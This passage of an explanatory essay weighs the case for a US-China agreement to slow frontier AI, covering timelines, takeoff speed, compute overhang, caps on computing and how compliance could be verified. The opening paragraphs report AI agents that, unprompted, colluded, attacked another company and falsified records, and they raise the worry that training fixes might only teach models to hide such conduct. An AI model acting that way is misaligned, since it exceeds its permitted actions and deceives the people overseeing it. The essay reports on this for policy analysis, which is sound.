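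A pessimist would answer that nobody had asked the agents to cooperate, attack another company or falsify records. They did so to reach a trivial goal, and a future system with a reason to deceive its overseers could use the same skills against them. According to Mother Jones, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

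The incident is hard to reconcile with the view that alignment takes almost no extra effort, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the problem needs engineering or new science. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. The engineering view would gain support if OpenAI found the cause and similar behaviour did not return in more capable models, while MIRI's view would gain support if OpenAI's fixes only taught models to hide the behaviour.

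### MacAskill and his critics

People who disagree about how hard alignment is can still want some of the same tools. The philosopher William MacAskill, who has put the risk from AI at 1 to 10 per cent, thought Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* skipped the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, when people could use each generation of AI to help align or control the next, slightly stronger one. He called the book's proposed global halt extremely unlikely and warned that it could backfire by letting laggards catch up.

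Rob Bensinger of MIRI took this to mean that governments should sit back and let companies race. He objected that MacAskill's plan needed too many things to go right, including gradual progress and competent developers. He argued that even a 90 per cent chance of success would be too low, since nobody would put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. He also doubted that gradual progress would help much, comparing it to driving off a lower cliff.

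MacAskill replied that Bensinger had misunderstood him. He thought it would be "extremely valuable to have the option to slow down AI development", and he did not oppose government monitoring of computing power. He wanted to try many measures at once, and feared that a campaign for a ban would draw people away from the easier ones or convince them that the situation was hopeless. He knew of a potential donor who took the risk seriously but dismissed AI safety work as an attempt to stop AI.

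Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who is less optimistic than MacAskill, also thought the book did not justify its claim that superintelligence built on current trends would almost certainly kill everyone. Bensinger replied that MIRI cared far more about agreement on monitoring and a possible halt than about whether the risk was 20 to 50 per cent or higher.

They still disagreed about when to slow down. MacAskill leaned towards thinking that somewhat faster progress now would be mildly good, partly because society would recognize the danger earlier, but he wanted to slow the later stage in which AI rapidly improves itself. MIRI wants to halt before that stage because it doubts that people could align the systems involved. Under either plan, governments would need to know where the large chip clusters are and be able to check whether they are idle. Under MIRI's, they would also need to restrict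 research, perhaps for decades.

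## How do timelines and the speed of progress change the case?

Short timelines make an international agreement more urgent, but also less likely to be ready in time. Timelines are beliefs about when AI will reach a stated level of capability. If a dangerous level is only a year away, the harm expected without an agreement (D) is close, but the share of it that an agreement prevents (r) falls towards zero if the harm occurs before inspections begin. If the dangerous level is decades away, governments have time to design a good agreement, but a cap adopted today could hold back useful AI for years before it prevented any harm.

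### How long treaties take

The last column of this table shows when an AI agreement would take effect if talks began in December 2026 and went at the same pace.

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | In force | Same pace from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 | Mid-2031 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1993 | 1997 | About 2044 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, final talks only | July 1963 | August 1963 | October 1963 | March 2027 |
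| Partial Test Ban Treaty, all talks | 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | Late 2031 |

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty quickly because they had already argued about a test ban for nearly five years. They also left out the hardest part, underground tests, because they could not agree on inspections. The treaty forbids nuclear tests only in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It needed only three ratifications to take effect, while the Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65.

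The United States and China could likewise start with a two-country deal on whatever they can already check. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors could begin visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, but most other verification methods need years of research. For example, Scher and Thiergart expected that a secure processor to monitor each AI chip would take up to two years to design and test before it could be fitted to existing chips. Work that began when they wrote that, in November 2024, could be finishing now.

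### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters give very different dates, partly because they are forecasting different things:

- The AI Futures Project expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028.
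- OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This is a target, and OpenAI has commercial reasons to set an ambitious one.
- The State of AI Report, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" in October but did not define AGI.
- The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of these forecasts, gives the panel's definition. AI must outperform the top tenth of human experts on 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

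An AI could take over research at an AI company well before it met the panel's definition, but that explains only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. The AI Futures Project's second milestone requires at least as much ability as the panel's definition, and the project's forecasters still think AI could reach it more than 20 years earlier.

The panel answered in April and May, before METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the main reason the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno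 a la IA* (2026). Since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent, even in its most aggressive model.

But the evidence comes from one company, which redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR measured progress mainly on tasks with clear answers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how people analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. If AI accounted for 80 per cent of that smaller acceleration, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI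 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so on this reading METR's result is unsurprising.

Small differences in growth rates also change the dates considerably. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that AI doubled the speed of coding at the leading companies. He thought companies could do without human programmers once AI made coding 20 times as fast, and that the extra speed (the multiple minus one) doubled every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, the date would be November 2027.

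Past forecasts give some reason to take short timelines seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Eighteen months is a short record, though, and forecasters who were right about an exponential trend can still fail to predict when that trend will change.

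Other forecasters shortened their timelines in November. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to HeadTopics' *1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He added that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when AI takes longer.

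By the AI Futures Project's figures, an agreement that took effect at the start of 2028 would have a 35 to 65 per cent chance of being too late to stop companies from building systems better than top experts. By the panel's median estimate, it would take effect about 22 years before such systems were built.

Lifland and colleagues therefore want the whole industry to pause and governments to reach an agreement afterwards. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a similar order, in which developers stop training new frontier models at once and the United States then negotiates with China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a halt by American companies alone would give negotiators about six months.

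### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It is separate from timelines. AI could match human researchers next year and then take a decade to far surpass them, or match them in 2045 and far surpass them within weeks.

A slow takeoff would give governments warnings and time to respond to them. Accidents would happen while systems were still weak enough to stop, and negotiators could revise a bad rule before it mattered most. Falling slightly behind would also be less dangerous for a government. A state that starts a month late would miss about 4 per cent of a two-year takeoff, but in a two-month takeoff the leader would already be halfway to superintelligence.

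A fast takeoff makes an agreement more valuable, because without one people would have little chance to correct mistakes. It also makes breaking the agreement more tempting, because even a small secret lead could be decisive. Each government would know that its rival felt the same temptation. Tan's model of preemption, in which each state rushes because it expects the other to deploy first, fits a fast takeoff better than a slow one.

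A late pause also becomes much harder to carry out. Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and pause afterwards works only if someone can recognise the right moment and stop everyone in time. MIRI's draft gives states 120 days to move their chips into monitored sites. That would leave about 20 months for safety work in a two-year takeoff, but in a three-month takeoff superintelligence would arrive a month before the deadline.

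Nobody knows how fast the takeoff will be. In August the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff, because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms. To allow for unknown bottlenecks, one of its forecasters also assumed a 25 per cent chance that the takeoff would last at least six months, regardless of the forecasting model's result. Christiano thinks AI that improves AI could reach superintelligence within months. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but its staff had changed their minds several times during the study and had little confidence in the conclusion.

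AI development is already fast by diplomatic standards. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. A treaty council that met every three months could have one or more new models to consider at each meeting.

### The overhang

A pause could cause a fast takeoff. If companies keep building data centres while a treaty forbids them to train stronger models, unused computing power accumulates. Researchers may also discover better algorithms that nobody is allowed to use. If the treaty then collapses, developers can use this backlog, known as an overhang, all at once.

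The AI Futures Project's own proposal would create a large overhang. *AI 2040* recommends a future called Plan A, in which an American-Chinese deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI would still improve during the delay, but mostly through more computing power, while governments held back better algorithms. The project's forecasters put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

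The research group Forethought worked out what would happen if the deal broke down, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*:

1. Total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.
2. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing makes the takeoff about five times as fast.
3. A 100-fold increase therefore makes it 25 times as fast, and a 10,000-fold increase makes it 625 times as fast.
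4. A takeoff that would have lasted a year without the deal would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The overhang argument should worry people with moderate estimates of the risk more than it worries MIRI. If an ordinary takeoff is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a faster one can hardly be worse. But if, without the deal, the risk of extinction would be only 10 per cent and a shortage of computing power would prevent any sudden takeoff, the deal could create a new danger.

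Plan A tries to prevent a breakdown by letting each country destroy the other's computing. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, within America's reach. Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy the American data centres and lose its own, and the Americans might already have copied their new models elsewhere. A country that hesitated for a few days might be too late.

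An agreement can also limit hardware. Forethought leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories at first, while algorithms improve slowly under supervision. Governments could add computing power later if they needed it, but they would find it very hard to tear down data centres worth trillions of dollars. However, better algorithms are easier to steal than buildings, and AI that improves through more computing power is probably easier to understand and align. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer overall.

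Governments could also control the restart, for instance by letting the training limit triple each year. Developers would then need just over four years to use a 100-fold overhang. But this works only if the agreement survives until the restart. A limit on hardware gives some protection even if the agreement collapses, because making more chips takes time.

### How a computing cap ages

Better algorithms weaken a cap on computing operations even when everyone obeys it. The cap limits physical computing but not software quality, so the product of the two, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy calls "effective compute", can keep growing.

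Suppose a result takes 10²⁵ operations today, the threshold in European law. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same result will take about 4 × 10²² operations in five years. Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, whose estimates range up to about 5.3. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about 4. If progress doubled in pace, as it roughly has at Anthropic, and all the acceleration came from algorithms, the threefold annual rate would become ninefold.

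| Efficiency gain each year | Operations needed after five years | Time on 16 H100 chips | Time until the result takes less than 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 × 10²² | 1 month | 6.3 years |
| 4 times | 1 × 10²² | 1 week | 5.0 years |
| 5.3 times | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 2 days | 4.2 years |
| 9 times | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 3 hours | 3.1 years |

MIRI's draft sets the limits of 16 H100s and 10²² operations. Today the same result would take 16 of these chips about 20 years. By the end of 2031, a cluster that inspectors never visit could achieve it in a month at the slowest rate in the table, or in an afternoon at the fastest.

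The table probably overstates how quickly a cap would become outdated. Its rates come from a period when researchers could test ideas freely on huge clusters, and a cap would slow that work. Many improvements also help only large models. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so small clusters would gain much less than the table implies.

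But algorithms can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. One contributor to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* thinks such jumps rarely happen with small amounts of computing, but an agreement that lasts for decades has to keep working even if one does.

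Inspectors would also have to look for many small sites working together. Developers would normally train a large model in a few big data centres, but Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to spread the work across sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. They suggest restricting how much data can flow in and out of each group of chips. A group of 128 chips could still run a model that answers users' questions, but could not efficiently help train a larger model elsewhere.

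Under Plan A, governments would also act if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. They could ration consumer chips or require manufacturers to redesign the chips so they can't train AI. Redesigned chips would spare households from inspection, although chips already in homes would remain.

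The alternative is to slow algorithmic progress. One reader of *AI 2040* wanted penalties for researchers who shared new discoveries. Kokotajlo replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's dangers. Another reader pointed out that secrecy would not keep a very efficient algorithm from the American and Chinese governments, and that either might run it without the other knowing.

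### Signing now, later or with a trigger

Governments could sign an agreement now and bring it into force at once, but it would have to be crude because most verification methods are not ready. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A, in which governments hurriedly make a rough deal and later build it into a mature regime. The risk is that the rough deal never improves, or that it imposes burdens for years before anyone needs it.

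If governments wait to sign an agreement, they will know more about AI and have better ways to check compliance. But chips will have spread further, inspectors may also have to monitor the use of existing models, and states may have built secret data centres.

A third possibility is to sign an agreement now but have its strictest limits take effect only after an agreed trigger. The trigger could be a serious accident, a test result, or evidence that AI has sped up AI research by a stated amount. Governments might find these limits easier to accept because they would hope never to need them and would not yet know exactly which of them the limits would hurt more.

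METR's study suggests that such a trigger would be hard to write. If the limits took effect once progress at any company had doubled in speed, nobody could say whether Anthropic had reached the trigger, because METR's best estimate of its speedup is 1.9 times, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the company has already crossed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised a report on where the company stands, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

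METR also needed access to unreleased models to reach its estimate. An agreement with this kind of trigger would therefore have to give inspectors access to companies immediately, even if its limits took effect later. Otherwise, a company or government could avoid the trigger by hiding its best results.

The rule for declaring that the trigger has been reached also matters. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but still hasn't taken effect, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. If the United States and China both had to agree that AI had reached the trigger, either could block the limits. If one could declare it alone, the state that was behind could halt development whenever it wanted.

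The choice among these options depends on both timelines and takeoff speed. The invented figures below show each option's net benefit.

| Option | Danger arrives soon | Danger arrives decades later |
|---|---|---|
| Sign now, in force at once | 5 | 1 |
| Sign later | 0 | 6 |
| Sign now, with a trigger | 3.5 | 4 |

The figure of 3.5 is an assumed three-in-four chance that the trigger works in time, multiplied by a benefit of 6, minus 1 for preparation. With these values, signing later is best if the chance that danger arrives soon is below about 36 per cent, the trigger is best between about 36 and 67 per cent, and bringing the agreement into force now is best above that.

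A fast takeoff can remove that middle range. If the limits would take effect in time in only one case out of four, the 3.5 falls to 0.5, and the trigger is never the best option. Governments that expect a fast takeoff should then act now if they think danger is more likely than not to arrive soon, and otherwise wait.

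## Is an agreement that can only be partly verified worth having?

States will be able to verify only some of the promises in any AI agreement they sign. The agreement can still be worth having if secret cheating brings little benefit, or if other states would discover serious cheating in time to stop it.

### What outsiders can find

Large data centres are the easiest thing to find. Companies usually announce them, and they use a great deal of electricity. A single H100 chip draws about as much power as an average home, as Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, pointed out, so a site with 50,000 of them draws as much as a town. Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out what each size looks like from outside:

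| H100s or equivalent | Power | Cooling equipment | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, unusual for so small a building | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Rarely |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | No |

In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody had tried to hide the sites in the test. If a state did hide a site, they could not rule out that it held 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

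Inspectors could also track AI chips. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Scher guesses that about three factories produce the main component, so inspectors could record every new chip as it leaves the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers might train one model across many small sites.

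Chips sold before the tracking began are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

Research leaves fewer traces than hardware, because a better algorithm may begin as an idea in one person's head and researchers can test some ideas on a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check that people are obeying limits on research, but Scher considers such checks one of the weak points in MIRI's plan. It is also hard to tell from outside what a computation is for, because a model can search for a medicine or a poison on the same chips with the same power use.

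### Looking inside a data centre

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to know what the chips are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so a cheat who got past one would still have to get past the rest.

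The table combines these layers with the methods for finding sites and chips.

| Method | What it shows | What it misses | Ready today? | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large buildings and cooling plants | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips do | Yes | Few |
| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | Sites with their own generators | Yes, if utilities cooperate | The location of other sensitive industry |
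| Chip tracking | Where new chips go | Smuggled chips and those sold earlier | Partly | Customers and stocks of chips |
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a site has, and whether any leave | What the chips compute | Yes, if the state admits them | The site's size and layout |
| Security features in chips | What code ran on each chip | Tampering by the owner or manufacturer | Basic versions only | Models, code and data, if the protection fails |
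| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Forbidden work disguised as declared work | Small pilots | Models and data, if the analysis leaks |
| Power meters and repeated computations | Whether declared work is real and accounts for the chips' time | Code written to imitate permitted work | Research and small pilots | Code and data that inspectors need to repeat the work |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and forbidden research | Small, loyal or well-coached teams | Yes | Anything the staff know |
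| National intelligence | Potentially any of the above | Hard to judge, because agencies hide their methods | Yes | Anything spies can steal |

Power meters and repeated computations would work together in what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting:

1. The data centre keeps a log of everything its chips do.
2. Power readings give a rough total for the computing done, which has to match the log.
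3. Inspectors pick log entries at random and repeat small pieces of the work in another data centre that both sides trust.
4. Inspectors add up the computing they could not verify. If there is too little for a forbidden training run, the site passes.

If 5 per cent of the entries were false and repeating the work exposed them, 100 random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. Showing that a site has stayed under a computing limit is harder when the limit is low. According to the figures in MIRI's draft, 10,000 H100s can do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. Inspectors would have to account for 99.7 per cent of such a site's work to show that it had not exceeded the draft's limit of 10²⁴. Koopmanschap and Barten also compare plans by Aguirre and by Miotti that set the limit at 10²⁷, which the site could not exceed within a year even if nobody watched it.

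Most of the technical methods are still at an early stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes the results, including failures. A method that works on a rack may fail in a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips.

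In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assessed which agreements states could verify under pessimistic assumptions, such as rapid progress in algorithms and training spread across many small sites. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious work. They expected verification of rules on AI weapons to remain limited even then. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November about human control of military AI is therefore among the hardest kinds to verify.

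Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near future, because they think physical access can often make up for missing technology. Their view is compatible with the Oxford one. Inspectors with physical access to a data centre can confirm that its chips are switched off without learning anything about a model. They need much better tools to confirm that running chips do only permitted work, without exposing that work. A complete halt at a known site is thus easier to verify than a limit on its use, though it also gives up more benefits.

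### Why better checks can be harder to accept

A state may refuse an effective verification method because it reveals too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves a state's compliance can also reveal its weaknesses to an enemy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this argument to AI and adds that progress on one part of the problem can make another part worse. For example, better software might find more signs of cheating in a data centre's logs, but it would also reveal more about the models trained there. The inspected state would then want to hand over less information, and sceptics in the other country could cite the gaps as a reason to demand more.

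Verification equipment could check a narrow claim, such as "these chips trained no new model", and report only yes or no. But neither government is likely to trust a device that only the other has examined. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore discusses how the two countries could pursue research on verification that both trust. Baker and colleagues warn that verification tools can concentrate power if they are also used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

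### When cheating does not pay

A simple illustration shows how good verification has to be. Let q be the chance that others detect cheating, G the gain from cheating undetected, and S the loss if caught. On average, cheating is worth

(1 − q) × G − q × S

It does not pay if this is below zero, which means that

q > G / (G + S)

If the gain from undetected cheating is 1 and the loss from being caught is 4, the chance of detection must exceed 20 per cent to deter cheating. If the loss stays at 4, the chance must exceed about 71 per cent when the gain is 10, and about 96 per cent when it is 100. A 50 per cent chance of detection might therefore deter a company from running a slightly larger experiment than the rules allow, but it would not deter a government that expects cheating to let it dominate the world.

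States can lower the threshold by making S larger. When G is 10, raising S from 4 to 8 lowers the necessary q from 71 to 56 per cent. States can raise S by making threats or by offering benefits that a cheat would lose. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency supports peaceful nuclear energy, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supports peaceful chemistry. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that an AI agreement could likewise share safe applications with its members.

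Combining methods raises the chance of finding a secret project. If three independent methods each have a 40 per cent chance of finding it, together they have a 78 per cent chance. But a small, loyal team working in isolation could defeat whistleblowers, interviews and spies all at once, so the true figure may be lower.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that states which understand superintelligence would have no reason to cheat. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people who expect cheating imagine a government that sees a 95 per cent chance of great power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They believe a government that judged the odds accurately would see the race as suicide.

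The formula can include this belief. Suppose that winning is worth 10, extinction is worth −100, and S is 4. A state that sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction expects a gain, G, of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, so q must exceed 53 per cent to deter it from cheating. If it sees a 10 per cent chance, G falls to −1, and it has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching. This is the trust game again, with fear of extinction partly replacing inspection.

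However, verification has to deter even the government least worried about extinction. A state can also cheat without trying to build superintelligence. It might secretly train a model that is better at cyberattacks, which could bring a military advantage with little risk of extinction.

### Detection before breakout

Breakout time is how long a party needs to reach a forbidden capability once it starts cheating. The deterrence condition assumes that a state caught cheating loses what it hoped to gain. If others catch it only after breakout, it may keep the gain and be too powerful to punish.

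Only detections that come in time should therefore count towards q. If others detect cheating 90 per cent of the time, but only half of those detections come early enough, q is 45 per cent. That is enough when G is 1 and S is 4, but much too low when G is 10.

Nuclear inspectors at the IAEA already aim to notice within about a month if a state diverts enough separated plutonium for a bomb, because the state could turn it into weapon parts within weeks. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits that, according to the US government, lengthened the time it needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. That gave other states more time to respond.

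An equivalent calculation for AI depends on how many chips are hidden and how much training the dangerous model needs. The table uses the figures in MIRI's draft, which imply that an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
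| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1 day | 12 days | 4 months |

Suppose AI training becomes dangerous at 10²⁷ operations, though nobody knows the real level. A state with 10,000 hidden chips would pass MIRI's limit within about a day but would need three more years to reach the dangerous level. If inspectors had a 30 per cent chance of finding the site each year, they would have a 66 per cent chance of finding it in time. A site with 100,000 chips would reach that level sooner, so at the same yearly rate they would have only an 11 per cent chance of finding it in time, although a site that large should be easier to find. Better algorithms would shorten all these times.

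A low limit is hard to verify exactly, but it leaves a wide margin between the first violation and the danger. A limit of 10²⁷ would be easier to check but would leave no margin in this example. States would need part of the margin to confirm the evidence, agree on a response and carry it out.

A government could also break the agreement openly, by expelling the inspectors and using the chips it had declared. A million H100s would reach 10²⁷ operations in 12 days, so even if other governments detected the breach instantly, they might not have time for any response except an attack.

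Will Fithian, his Berkeley colleague Wesley Holliday and other researchers have proposed a "hardwired pause" to close off this route. Factories would stop making chips that can efficiently train frontier models and switch to "inference-only" chips, which run existing models. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* explains that these chips would restrict certain operations that training requires. As the older chips left service, a government that expelled inspectors would have few chips it could use for training.

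In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three members of the group estimate that training models well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Throughout that time, a cheat would have to convince the world that the chips were being used for something else. They accept that the plan needs a thorough census of existing chips, and that evasion could become easier as algorithms improve. Until the old chips were gone, there would also be a danger that a party would openly break the agreement and use them.

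### Three treaties with gaps

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and Daley observes that neither came from a scientific calculation.

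The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground tests because the parties could not agree on how to verify them. It ended American, Soviet and British tests everywhere else, and radioactive fallout declined. But it did not stop the arms race. About three quarters of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place underground, most of them after 1963. France and China never signed, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. A limit on giant AI training runs could have a similar result if developers moved to smaller runs and better algorithms.

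The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a violation, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and nobody could inspect the site to settle the matter. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

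The Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet scientist who defected, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans had given up theirs. Both governments had promised to do so, but without inspections the United States could not prove that it had kept its promise. The convention has still helped to make these weapons illegitimate. Nearly every country has joined, and no government now openly claims a right to have them. A state that wants them has to work in secret, which makes it harder to recruit scientists and train troops.

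Nuclear inspections have had successes and failures. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors deserve some of the credit, along with American promises to defend allies. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the treaty in 1991, and inspectors then checked its account of the programme.

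Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while international inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The inspectors learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. States responded by drafting the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. In North Korea, inspectors found evidence in 1992 that the government had understated its plutonium production. The government expelled them ten years later, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Early detection did not prevent the test because other states never agreed on a response that stopped the programme.

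AI inspectors would face some of the same problems as nuclear inspectors, without all of their advantages. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) uses nuclear safeguards as a guide for AI. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and measure its radiation, but a copied model has no mass, and a finished computation may leave no physical trace.

### Is partial restraint better than none?

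An agreement can reduce the danger even if some people break it. Suppose ten projects each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the combined risk about 10 per cent. If an agreement stops eight and the other two continue in secret, the risk falls to 2 per cent. Secrecy might make the remaining projects less careful, but each would have to become almost five times as dangerous for the agreement to do no good. A cheat would also have to work more slowly, with fewer chips and colleagues.

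Imperfect inspections can also give honest states enough confidence to keep their promises. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to comply or cheat. If inspectors who would catch a cheat half the time find nothing, the government should raise its estimate of the chance that the rival is complying to 67 per cent. If they would catch a cheat 80 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise to 83 per cent. In the trust game with a moderately harmful catastrophe, a state needed 79 per cent confidence before it would pause, so only the better inspections would be enough.

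Rivals can benefit from talking even without inspections to catch cheating. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the US-China dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are meant to prevent accidental escalation without limiting either side's AI.

A crisis may also lead to an agreement before anyone has time to design one. Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the security consultancy Gladstone AI, thinks a treaty is a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. But he expects a deadly AI accident to bring Trump and Xi together to seek a halt. He told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the United States does not yet have the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. Experience with a modest agreement could leave inspectors,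 equipment and working contacts ready for such a crisis.

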